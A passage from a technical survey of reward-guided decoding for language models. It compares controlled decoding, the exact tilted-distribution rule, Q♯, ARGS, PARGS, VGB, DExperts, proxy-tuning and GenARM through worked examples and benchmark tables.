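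Suppose the first of two equally likely tokens always leads to a reward of 0.5, and the second leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have a value of 0.5, so controlled decoding leaves them at 50% each for any λ. With λ = 4, the exact weights are e² = 7.4 for the first and (e⁰ + e⁴)/2 = 27.8 for the second, so the exact rule gives the second token a probability of 27.8/35.2, or 79%.

The exact rule appears to favor risk because it accounts for the guide's effect on later tokens. Those tokens determine whether the reward is 0 or 1, and guidance at λ = 4 raises the chance of the good ending from 50% to 98%. Controlled decoding scores the second token as if there would be no further guidance. Its 50/50 split would be right if the guide were switched off after one token. With the guide left on, controlled decoding earns an expected reward of 0.74 in this example, and the exact rule earns 0.88.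 The exact rule also departs further from the base model, but the objective for whole texts already penalizes this, and the exact rule still scores 2.87 against 2.66 for controlled decoding.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a harsher example. One branch has a certain reward of 0.1, and the other has a 5% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise yields 0. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so as λ grows, controlled decoding ends up always taking the first branch, for a reward of 0.1, while the exact rule ends up taking the second and reaching the ending worth 1. At λ = 10 with equally likely branches, controlled decoding takes the first branch 62% of the time and the exact rule takes it less than 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues add that controlled decoding can also end up further from the base model if the base model rarely takes the first branch. That comparison counts only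 the choice of branch. Reaching the rare good ending adds log 20, or about 3, to the exact rule's divergence, so controlled decoding doesn't always diverge further.

For the film reviews, where every reward is 0 or 1, the exact weight of a token with value p is 1 + p(e^λ − 1).

| Next token | Base probability | Value | Controlled decoding, λ = 4 | Exact rule, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
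| fine | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| superb | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

As λ increases further, the exact rule's probabilities approach 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47, the values given by conditioning on a positive review. Controlled decoding keeps shifting probability toward "superb" until it writes that word every time.

This difference affects whose preference the text expresses. Suppose that one more choice after the opening word settles whether each review is positive. Among positive reviews, controlled decoding at λ = 4 then multiplies the base model's odds of opening with "superb" rather than "dull" by 3.2. Both reviews earn a reward of exactly 1, and the increase is measured against the base model's own odds, so the added preference for "superb" comes from the approximation. Someone who inferred the reward from the guided reviews would wrongly conclude that positive reviews opening with "superb"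 earn more.

When λ is small, the exact rule and controlled decoding give similar results. In the two-token example, λ = 0.4 would give the second token 50.5% under the exact rule, barely more than under controlled decoding. To a first approximation, the ordinary average gives the right tilt when the scaled rewards are small. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses this argument to defend the average in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps.

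### Guides built on the exact weight

The CD-FUDGE regression would learn the exact weight if its target were exp(λr) instead of r, because minimizing squared error still gives the average. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes the loss in this form. However, at λ = 10, rewards between 0 and 1 become targets between 1 and about 22,000, so a few excellent responses dominate the training. A scorer trained this way also works for only one λ.

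Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by learning the whole distribution of rewards that the base model would receive from each prefix. Their program then calculates the exact weight for any λ from this distribution. In mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong, a single number describes the distribution: the probability p that the base model will reach the right answer. Controlled decoding also uses p and differs only in setting the weight to exp(λp).

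They guided 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, using a guide with about 1 billion parameters and a λ of 10. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| Base model and test | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
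|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

Q♯ improves accuracy over controlled decoding by at most 2.2 percentage points, but it does so with half the divergence or less. The formulas suggest this is because controlled decoding strongly favours the better of two promising tokens but barely favours the better one when success is rare. At λ = 10, it favours a token with a 50% chance of success over one with a 40% chance by a factor of 2.7, while the exact rule favours it by a factor of 1.25. When the chances are 1% and 0.1%, the factor is 1.1 for controlled decoding and nearly 10 for the exact rule.

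The formula may not account for all of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues also trained their guide with a loss suited to right-or-wrong answers and then collected a second round of data. In their tests on GSM8K, replacing the squared error with this loss raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3%, and the second round raised it to 83.5%. These gains are as large as the gap between the two methods in the table. On a path-finding puzzle, controlled decoding did about as well as Q♯, so the approximation doesn't always hurt performance.

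A guide can also be much smaller than the base model. The 1-billion-parameter guide raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. With the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, first-attempt accuracy rose by about a point, but majority-vote accuracy over eight answers fell slightly.

### Training on guided text

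A prefix scorer trained only on the base model's responses can be accurate for ordinary prefixes but poor for the unusual ones that guidance leads to, because those rarely appear in its training data. Two methods from 2025 address this by collecting training data with the guide switched on, but they define value differently.

Zhou and colleagues had the guided model write up to a random point and the base model finish the text. This makes the prefixes more like those in guided text, while the endings still come from the base model, as the exact formula requires. They got most of the benefit from one extra round.

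Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, let the guided model write the whole response and trained the next scorer on the response's reward. They argue that value should mean the expected reward when the best possible guided model finishes the text. This definition corrects the false assumption in controlled decoding, but overcorrects. In the example with two tokens, the second has an expected reward of 0.98 under good guidance. Using 0.98 in the rule instead of 0.5 gives that token a probability of 87%, compared with 79% under the exact rule. The exact weight corresponds to a value of 0.83, because it subtracts a penalty for departing from the base model to reach the good ending.

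The practice still worked well enough. They sampled four responses for each prompt and trained the scorer in two rounds. On chatbot dialogues, with a search over blocks, the average reward was about 2.7 for a FUDGE-style scorer, 2.8 after the first round and 3.1 after the second. A third round added only 0.05. On summaries, most of the improvement came from sampling four responses, since the second round raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3. GPT-4, which was not used in training, preferred the guided dialogues to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the FUDGE-style scorer. The test had only 300 dialogues, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Their program still chooses among continuations that are likely under the base model, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot find a good response entirely outside the base model's usual range.

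Earlier work by Liu and colleagues used the value network that PPO trains alongside the language model, which most developers discard after training. This network guided the tree search that turned "bad" into "person" in the sentiment task. It estimates the reward to come when the fine-tuned model finishes the text, minus the penalty for departing from the original model. In that respect it is closer to the exact weight than the average in controlled decoding is, though Liu and colleagues used it to guide the fine-tuned model rather than the original one. In tests of helpful and harmless chatbots, human raters preferred the search's responses to the same model's ordinary ones by 5 percentage points.

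Other recent work has moved towards longer blocks. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) guided models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. They trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning texts, each labelled correct, incorrect or unfinished. The value model can score any prefix, but it worked best when the program used it only once every 4,096 tokens. The program extends each partial solution in a set in two ways and keeps the better half of the results. At the end, it picks the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, each weighted by its value.

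On four high-school competitions, a base model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 19.4% of the problems with one attempt. With a budget of 256 attempts, a simple majority vote reached 39.7%, a vote weighted by the value model reached 43.2%, and the search reached 45.7%. Choosing blocks during generation thus accounts for only 2.5 points of the gain, and most of the rest comes from having many attempts to vote on. The search's advantage over a simple vote was about the same for a base model of 7 billion parameters (56.4% against 50.5%) but small for one of 14 billion (61.0% against 59.6%). In all three cases, the value model ranked unfinished solutions by the smallest model's chance of completing them, even when a larger model was generating the text.

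## Scoring unfinished text

Reward models learn from comparisons of finished responses, but a guide has to score responses that break off in the middle. One solution is to train a value function. Another, which avoids the extra training, is to run the reward model on the unfinished text and use its score. This raises the question of whether the guide is consistent, meaning that its scores for prefixes all follow from a single ranking of finished texts. If so, we can use that ranking to see what the guide favours. Otherwise, it isn't obvious that the guide favours any finished text over another, even though it changes the probability of every token.

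### A reward model at every token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used the cheaper solution. At each step, their program takes the k tokens that the base model rates most likely, adds each one to the prefix and runs the reward model on the result. Each token v then gets the score

score(v) = LM(v | x) + w × r(x, v)

where LM is the base model's output for v, r is the reward model's score for the lengthened prefix, and w is the guidance strength. The program either takes the token with the highest score or samples from the softmax of the scores.

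For the main experiment, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on the preferred responses in Anthropic's collection. Their reward model matched the human choice on 74.58% of validation pairs. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, taking the top-scoring token raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. This is weak evidence of better responses, because the same reward model guided and scored the text. GPT-4, a more independent judge, compared responses to 300 prompts, and ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time.

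As the weight w on the reward model's scores increased, the average reward that the same model gave the finished texts rose up to a point and then fell. In over-optimisation, by contrast, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality drops. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term rewards. If so, some tokens that scored well on unfinished text led to finished texts that scored lower.

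Reward-augmented decoding, which Deng and Raffel introduced in 2023, also adjusts each token's probability with a reward model, but trains that model differently. The training loss sums squared errors along the text, so that the score of each prefix moves towards the score of the whole text. This resembles CD-FUDGE, except that the texts come from a dataset of human preferences rather than from the base model.

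### What comparisons of whole texts leave open

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer text X to text Y with probability σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that if the data contain only complete texts, a reward model can fit the choices perfectly while giving prefixes any scores. Their proof splits a text's reward into one contribution per token. The comparisons depend only on the sum of these contributions, and infinitely many sets of contributions have the same sum.

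Their example is a reward model that gives zero to every token except the last, which receives the whole reward. It ranks finished texts correctly. During decoding, however, it adds zero to every candidate token's score until the last token, so the base model writes almost the entire response unguided.

The theorem concerns what the training data determine, but a real network's scores for unfinished text aren't random. A network that has learned to mark down insults will probably mark down an unfinished text that contains one. Rashid and colleagues tested how well this works by asking two people which of two summaries looked more promising, with some of the summaries cut short. Leaving out ties, the reward model's preferences matched theirs on 80% of the complete pairs. Agreement was 50% when the summaries stopped a quarter of the way through, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters. With only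 ten pairs at each length, none of these figures is reliable on its own, but three results near chance are harder to dismiss.

Rashid and colleagues apply their criticism to both ARGS and reward-augmented decoding. The criticism fits ARGS better, because reward-augmented decoding does train on prefixes, though with a different loss.

### Training on prefixes

The 2024 paper's remedy, PARGS, cuts both responses in a pair at the same length and trains the reward model to prefer the beginning of the preferred response. As in FUDGE, each prefix inherits the label of its complete text. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the chance that a full response starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second. That chance depends on the endings in the dataset rather than those the base model would write.

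Rashid and colleagues tested this using a large version of GPT-2 as the base model for Reddit summaries and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr for UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. The table gives the average reward over 100 texts, as scored by a reward model that did not guide PARGS.

| Method | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
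| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, taking the top score | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 2.41 | not tested |

ARGS improved the summaries a good deal, so its prefix scores can't have been arbitrary on that task. Training on prefixes improved them further, and GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary to the ARGS one 73% of the time. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 42% of comparisons and declared a tie in 23%. In a small human evaluation with 20 judgements, PARGS beat ARGS in 45% and tied in 50%. On dialogues from Anthropic's collection, the gain in reward over ARGS and controlled decoding was not statistically significant. In English-to-German translation, the BLEU scores were 29.4 for ARGS, 31.7 for the unguided model and 33.2 for PARGS, but error margins of about 3.5 points make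 these results largely inconclusive.

For the summaries, Rashid and colleagues trained the reward model on twice as many partial texts as complete ones, which took about two hours. Using equal numbers halved the time but lowered the average reward from 2.36 to 1.64. Decoding takes more computation because the reward model must run once for each of ten candidate tokens. This added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2, but only 0.47 times for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is much larger than its reward model. Best-of-10 sampling adds nine times the base model's computation, whichever base model is used.

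PARGS also has a theoretical drawback, because its scores define a separate tilted distribution for prefixes of each length, and these distributions are generally inconsistent with each other. For example, cutting the ten-token prefixes back to nine tokens gives different probabilities from those of the nine-token distribution. PARGS gives the tenth token a probability proportional to the ten-token prefix's probability divided by the nine-token prefix's. If both distributions came from a single distribution over whole texts, this ratio would be that distribution's next-token probability. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch because the exact calculation requires a sum over every possible ending.

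### Scoring by the best ending

A year later, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised their own remedy, PARGS. Suppose the dataset has three comparisons, in which the best text beats a second text and the second text beats each of two poor ones. The best text and the two poor ones begin identically, while the second text begins differently. The shared beginning wins only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS gives it a lower score than the other beginning, although only the shared one can lead to the best text. The score reflects how often a prefix happens to have a bad continuation in the dataset.

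They make a similar objection to controlled decoding. In their example, the base model follows one prefix with endings worth 6 and −6 equally often, and another with an ending worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favours the second. They propose instead to score a prefix by its best possible ending, which means training the guide to satisfy

V(x) = max V(x, v), over all tokens v

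at every unfinished prefix. The scores would then be 6 and 4. They argue that a guide meant to improve the base model shouldn't depend on that model's habits.

Whether this is right depends on the aim. Someone who wants only the highest reward should score unfinished text by its best possible ending, because always taking the top-scoring token then leads to the best text. Scoring by the average ending can miss that text, as in the earlier choice between a certain reward of 0.1 and a 5% chance of 1.

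For the tilted distribution, however, the guide has to depend on the base model. At λ = 1, the exact weights for the two prefixes in the example with 6, −6 and 4 are about 202 and 55, a ratio of 3.7. Scoring by the best ending gives a ratio of 7.4, because it ignores that the base model writes the good ending only half the time. At λ = 0.1, the exact weights are 1.19 and 1.49, so the prefix with the reliable ending ranks higher, as it does in controlled decoding.

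The new guide is also faster because it scores every token in the vocabulary in a single run, which cut the average time to generate a summary from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. Rashid and colleagues describe its performance as competitive with earlier methods.

### How small errors grow

A trained scorer is never exact, and its small errors may grow over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues examine this for guides that estimate the exact token weight, which is the average of exp(λr) over the base model's endings. In their simplest example, the base model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and the goal is a string without c. An exact guide would pick a or b with probability 0.5 each at every step.

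Now suppose the guide overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10% and scores every other prefix correctly. The weights for *a* and *b* are then in the ratio 1.1 to 1, so the chance of *a* rises from 0.500 to 1.1/2.1, or 0.524. This hardly matters in one step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected number of *a*'s rises from 500 to 524, with a standard deviation of about 16. Over 10,000 steps, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, with a standard deviation of only 50.

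The same growth appears when someone reads one string and guesses whether the exact or the faulty guide produced it. The best possible guesser would be right 51% of the time with one letter, 59% with 100, 77% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. The shift in the count grows in proportion to the string's length, but random variation grows only with the square root of the length, so the error relative to that variation also grows with the square root.

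A guide can also fail if its scores reflect each token only after the program has chosen it. In a second example, the base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, the reward is the share of ones, and λ is set so that each one multiplies a text's weight by e. Exact guidance would write a one 73% of the time. Suppose instead that the guide always returns the correct score for the prefix without its last token. Every score is then within a factor of two of the correct one, but both candidates for the next token get the same score, so the guide has no effect and the text contains 50% ones.

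### Deleting tokens

That information would still be useful if the program could go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with an empty response.
2. It gives the option of deleting the last token a weight equal to the guide's score for the current prefix.
3. It gives the option of adding token v a weight equal to v's base probability times the guide's score for the lengthened prefix.
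4. With probability 1/2 it does nothing. Otherwise it draws one of these options in proportion to their weights.
5. After a fixed number of steps it stops. If the response is complete, the program returns it, and if not, it starts again.

When the scores are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for deleting one, so the program is equally likely to add or delete. When a prefix scores higher than its continuations do on average, the program is more likely to delete than to add. With the late guide, it has a 65% chance of deleting a zero it has just written and a 41% chance of deleting a one.

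The finished texts come out in the right proportions because additions and deletions balance. Take a prefix x and the longer prefix x, v. The base probability of x times the weight for adding v equals the base probability of x, v times the weight for deleting v, since both products equal π0(x, v) times the score of x, v. In the long run, the program therefore makes each addition as often as the matching deletion. The time it spends at any response, complete or not, is proportional to the response's base probability times the total weight of the moves available there. A finished text X allows only one move, deleting its last token, so it appears in proportion to π0(X) times its final score. The scores of unfinished prefixes affect only how long the process takes.

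VGB generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989. It can be slow, because the number of steps it needs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Restarting after incomplete responses raises this to the cube, though a known modification brings it back to the square. The guarantee of exact proportions requires the true reward for finished texts and a limit on how wrong any prefix score can be. For cases where only the average error is limited and the true reward is unavailable, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that VGB is unlikely to miss many of the texts that exact guidance would write.

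In their experiments, the program stopped at the first complete text, which saves time but can bias the result. In one test, a small language model had to complete strings of round and square brackets so that every bracket closed correctly. Its training data contained mostly square brackets, but the prefix had only round ones. The table gives the results for 3,000 completions per method.

| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Steps per text |
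|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Guided token by token | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 4 tokens | 92.4% | 25 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Choosing the best candidate at each token gives slightly more correct strings than VGB but produces the same few repeatedly. Momentum makes the program less likely to switch between adding and deleting, which cuts the number of steps by about four fifths. In a second test, which supplied the true reward at the end, Rohatgi and colleagues compared the positions of the opening brackets with those exact guidance would produce. Ordinary VGB came closer than token-by-token guidance on all 12 prefixes. The error fell from 0.536 to 0.179 in the best case and from 0.324 to 0.300 in the worst. The version with momentum did no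 better than token-by-token guidance in this test.

The results on pretrained language models are less clear. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but the methods did about equally well on the types of object and the variety of the test cases. In another task, the model had to write 32 tokens without the letter e. Unaided, it succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. Blocking every token with an e led to a story about buying "two hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings. All of these texts were short, and the extra steps would require far more computation on long responses, where errors can accumulate most.

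### Does a consistent guide have a preference?

Rohatgi and colleagues remark that errors don't grow in this way if the guide's scores are the exact value function of some reward, even the wrong one. This is the strict meaning of consistency, and it requires Bellman's identity, which says that each unfinished prefix's score equals the average score of its continuations. The guide that overrates the letter a fails this test, because the one-letter continuations of a prefix ending in b score on average 5% higher than the prefix itself.

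With a consistent guide, the intermediate scores cancel, so the probability of a finished text is π0(X) times its final score, divided by a constant. If every final score is within 10% of its correct value, every text's probability is within 21% of its correct value, however long the text is. The inconsistent guide's scores are also within 10% of their correct values, but it makes a string of 100 a's about 105 times as probable as it should be.

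A consistent guide has a definite preference, which may be mistaken, in the sense that its scores rank finished texts. Those scores give, up to a constant, the exact factors by which guidance multiplies the texts' base probabilities. This does not show that an inconsistent guide changes token probabilities without ranking whole texts.

The second half is wrong, because any guide leads to some probability for each finished text, and dividing this by the base probability gives a factor that ranks the text against others. In the three-letter example, the factor is 1.1 times larger for each additional a, so the factor for 100 a's is almost 14,000 times the factor for 100 b's. A consistent guide that rewarded each a by 10% would produce the same probabilities at every step, so the two guides can't be told apart by their output. They differ in how they score strings. The consistent guide's score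 includes a factor of 1.1 for every a in the string. The inconsistent guide scores a finished string 1.1 if its last letter is a and 1 if it is b, whatever the other 99 letters are.

Text steered by an inconsistent guide can therefore follow a ranking that isn't in the guide's own scores for finished texts, and part of that ranking can come from the base model. Suppose a film review opens with the plot or the acting, equally often, and ends in praise or criticism of it. Under the base model, the review ends in praise half the time if it opens with the plot, but one time in ten if it opens with the acting. The guide gives both openings the same score, then scores praise 4 and criticism 1, much like the reward model that gives its score only at the last token. Guidance multiplies the probability of praise for the acting by 3.1 and of praise for the plot by only 1.6, although the guide scores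 them equally. If the base model's probabilities for the plot and the acting were swapped, praise for the plot would gain more.

A consistent guide would multiply both kinds of praise by 2.1. To do so, it must score the openings 2.5 and 1.3, which are averages over the endings this base model writes. If the base model had the opposite tendencies, the same guide would multiply praise for the plot by 4.1 and praise for the acting by 1.1. Whether a guide is consistent therefore depends on the base model. Scoring each opening by its best ending gives both a 4 whatever the base model does, but equal scores bring back the factors of 3.1 and 1.6. So even if every prefix score comes from one ranking of finished texts, the guided output may not follow that ranking.

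The decoding procedure also affects which praise becomes more likely, even when the base model and the guide stay the same. With the guide that scores both openings equally, VGB run for long enough would make both kinds of praise 2.1 times as likely, because it corrects for the prefix scores. If it stopped at the first complete review, as in the experiments, praise for the acting would be 2.7 times as likely and praise for the plot 1.8 times.

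Some evidence suggests that consistency helps in practice. Earlier work found that value functions derived from language models' probabilities seem to guide individual tokens better than separately trained ones. Rohatgi and colleagues explain this by the fact that the derived functions are consistent by construction. Autoregressive reward models, which also score text one token at a time, build on the same link between probabilities and rewards.

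## Language models as guides

Two language models, one with extra training and one without, can form a guide that is consistent by construction. The guide scores each token by how much the extra training changed its probability. These changes in probability already determine a reward, so the guide needs no separate reward model.

### The reward implied by fine-tuning

Suppose that fine-tuning on a reward r has reached its ideal solution, the tilted distribution. Write π⁻ for the model before tuning, π⁺ for the model after it and β for the cost of departing from π⁻. For a response X to a given prompt,

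π⁺(X) = π⁻(X) exp(r(X)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(X) = β log( π⁺(X) / π⁻(X) ) + β log Z

Z is a sum over all possible responses, so the last term depends only on the prompt. The first term is the implicit reward.

With the film example's rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, Z is 0.62 + 0.38e, or about 1.65. Tuning multiplies the probability of each positive review by 1.64 and that of each other review by 0.61. The logarithms of these factors are 0.50 and −0.50, which differ from the original rewards but are still exactly 1 apart. The two models therefore determine the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not between responses to different prompts.

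*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this link to train a language model on pairs of responses. The method, DPO, puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

The formula also works in reverse. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the ideal solution for some reward, namely its own implicit reward. One of their examples is Vicuna, which has an implicit reward even though its developers used no reward when they trained it to imitate conversations with ChatGPT. An implicit reward thus describes what training changed, whether or not anyone's preferences caused the change.

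### One contribution per token

The probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

log( π⁺(X) / π⁻(X) ) = Σ log( π⁺(v | x) / π⁻(v | x) ), summed over each token v of X and its prefix x

If π⁺ is exactly the tilted model, each term is the change in the logarithm of the exact weight, which is the average of exp(r/β) over endings sampled from π⁻. In a positive review that opens with "dull", that word contributes −0.34 and the rest of the review +0.84, for a total of 0.50. In one that opens with "superb", the word contributes +0.43 and the rest +0.07, for the same total. A token's contribution measures how it changes the reward the finished text is likely to get, so "dull" can score negatively even if the reward doesn't penalise the word itself.

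The split also doesn't show which tokens were responsible for the reward. The fine-tuning objective depends only on the total, so the same two models fit a reward given all at the end and one spread across the tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that each way of assigning rewards to tokens corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each possible next token if the best choices follow, but someone still has to choose how to assign the rewards.

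The split also loses its guarantee when the guide steers a different base model. The ratios satisfy Bellman's identity for endings written by π⁻, and another model may write different endings. The consistent guide for film reviews in the previous section gives the same results as such a pair. When that guide steered a base model with the opposite tendencies, it favoured praise for the plot over praise for the acting, although the reward treats them alike. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate for this reason. The exact rule requires a sum over all complete responses, so their program normalises the probabilities at each token instead.

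### Expert and anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used the ratio before this theory of implicit rewards existed. Their rule is

new probability of v ∝ π0(v | x) × ( π⁺(v | x) / π⁻(v | x) )^λ

Here π⁺ is an "expert" fine-tuned on desirable text, and π⁻ is an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on undesirable text. GeDi also compares two such distributions, but uses them to compute the probability of a class. DExperts first discards tokens with low probability under the base model, so that a large ratio cannot make them likely.

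To reduce toxicity, the researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic online comments. The base model, GPT-2 Large, then wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, with λ = 2. The table shows how often an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 as toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

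| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small guides | 11.8% | 38.2 |

The expert alone was only slightly less toxic than the base model, so most of the effect comes from the contrast between expert and anti-expert. Human raters saw a smaller improvement, probably in part because they compared single continuations rather than the worst of 25. They judged DExperts less toxic than the base model 10% more often than the reverse.

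The guides also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu, Sap and colleagues could access only through a commercial service. The service returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and reweighting them cut the toxicity figure from 51.5% to 11.1%.

### Small guides for large models

Emulated fine-tuning, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, uses the same formula with λ = 1. The base model π0 is a large model without fine-tuning, and π⁺ and π⁻ are the fine-tuned and untuned versions of a small one. If π0 and π⁻ were the same model, they would cancel and leave π⁺. Because π0 is larger, the result is meant to resemble a fine-tuned version of the large model.

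Their example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but the wrong city. The large model gives a high probability to the right city, but also to his year of birth. The ratio between the small models' probabilities favours places over years, and the large model supplies the right city.

The researchers tested the method on the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using guides of 7 billion parameters with base models of 65 to 180 billion. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, the combination reached nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. The reverse combination, with a large pair guiding a small base model, improved helpfulness more than accuracy. GPT-4 scored the responses, and its judgments of whether a response contained any factual error matched those of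 human annotators only 61% of the time. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call the same rule proxy-tuning. They report that, with Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter guide, it closed on average 91% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 13-billion-parameter models, and 88% of the gap for the 70-billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentages for the larger model.

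| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned, alone | 70B guided | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School arithmetic, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

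The 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured from the untuned model. That model continues text rather than answering questions, so almost any tuned model beats it. By the same measure, the small tuned model alone closes about 76% of the gap. A stricter measure, which Mitchell and colleagues used, starts from the small tuned model. By that measure, the guided model closes 70% of the remaining gap on instructions, 31% on arithmetic and 27% on the multiple-choice questions. There is no gap to close on toxicity or the open-ended version of the misleading questions, because the small tuned model already matches or beats the large one.

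Guides tuned for a single task did better. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on trivia questions scored 55.8% alone and raised the 70-billion-parameter model to 62.7%, compared with 63.1% for tuning the larger model directly. A guide tuned on arithmetic scored 40.6% alone and 53.9% when combined with the larger model, about halfway to the 67.9% from direct tuning.

Programming was a failure by the stricter measure. The small code model solved 68.9% of one set of problems within ten attempts. When it guided the 13-billion-parameter model, the combination solved 65.7%, and with the 70-billion-parameter model it solved 70.7%, against 89.2% for direct tuning. On a second set, the small model alone beat both combinations. Grouping the formula as π⁺ × (π0/π⁻) suggests why. The larger base model helps only by its difference from the small untuned model, and general training at a larger scale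 apparently added little that the code model could use. (That one product allows both groupings also matters for deciding which model owns the result.)

### A single model as the reward

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, dispense with π⁻. They train one language model πr so that its log-probability for a whole response acts as the reward, using the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of complete responses. The decoding rule is

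new probability of v ∝ π0(v | x) × πr(v | x)^λ

They prove that this form can represent any reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof turns the rewards into a probability distribution by taking the exponential of each response's reward and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all responses. They also prove that only one distribution fits each reward, so once the rewards of all complete texts are fixed, the score of every token is fixed too. This answers part of Rashid and colleagues' objection to ordinary reward models.

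The fixed scores are still wrong for sampling token by token, because they count all endings equally, however often the base model writes them. For the same film reviews, a perfectly trained πr gives the plot and acting openings the same probability, since each can lead to one review of each kind. It therefore favours praise for the acting, like the previous section's inconsistent guide, whereas the tilted distribution would raise the probability of both kinds of praise equally. The theorem guarantees that rewards of this form exist, but it does not guarantee that the sampler reaches the tilted distribution.

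Guiding with πr can also have the side effect of lowering the sampling temperature. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues started training πr from the same 7-billion-parameter model that served as the base, and decoded with λ = 1. Before any training, the rule would have squared the base model's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at half the temperature. Part of GenARM's improvement may therefore come from favoring words that were already probable under the base model, rather than from the preference data. A guide made from a ratio starts at 1 for every token, so it doesn't have this effect.

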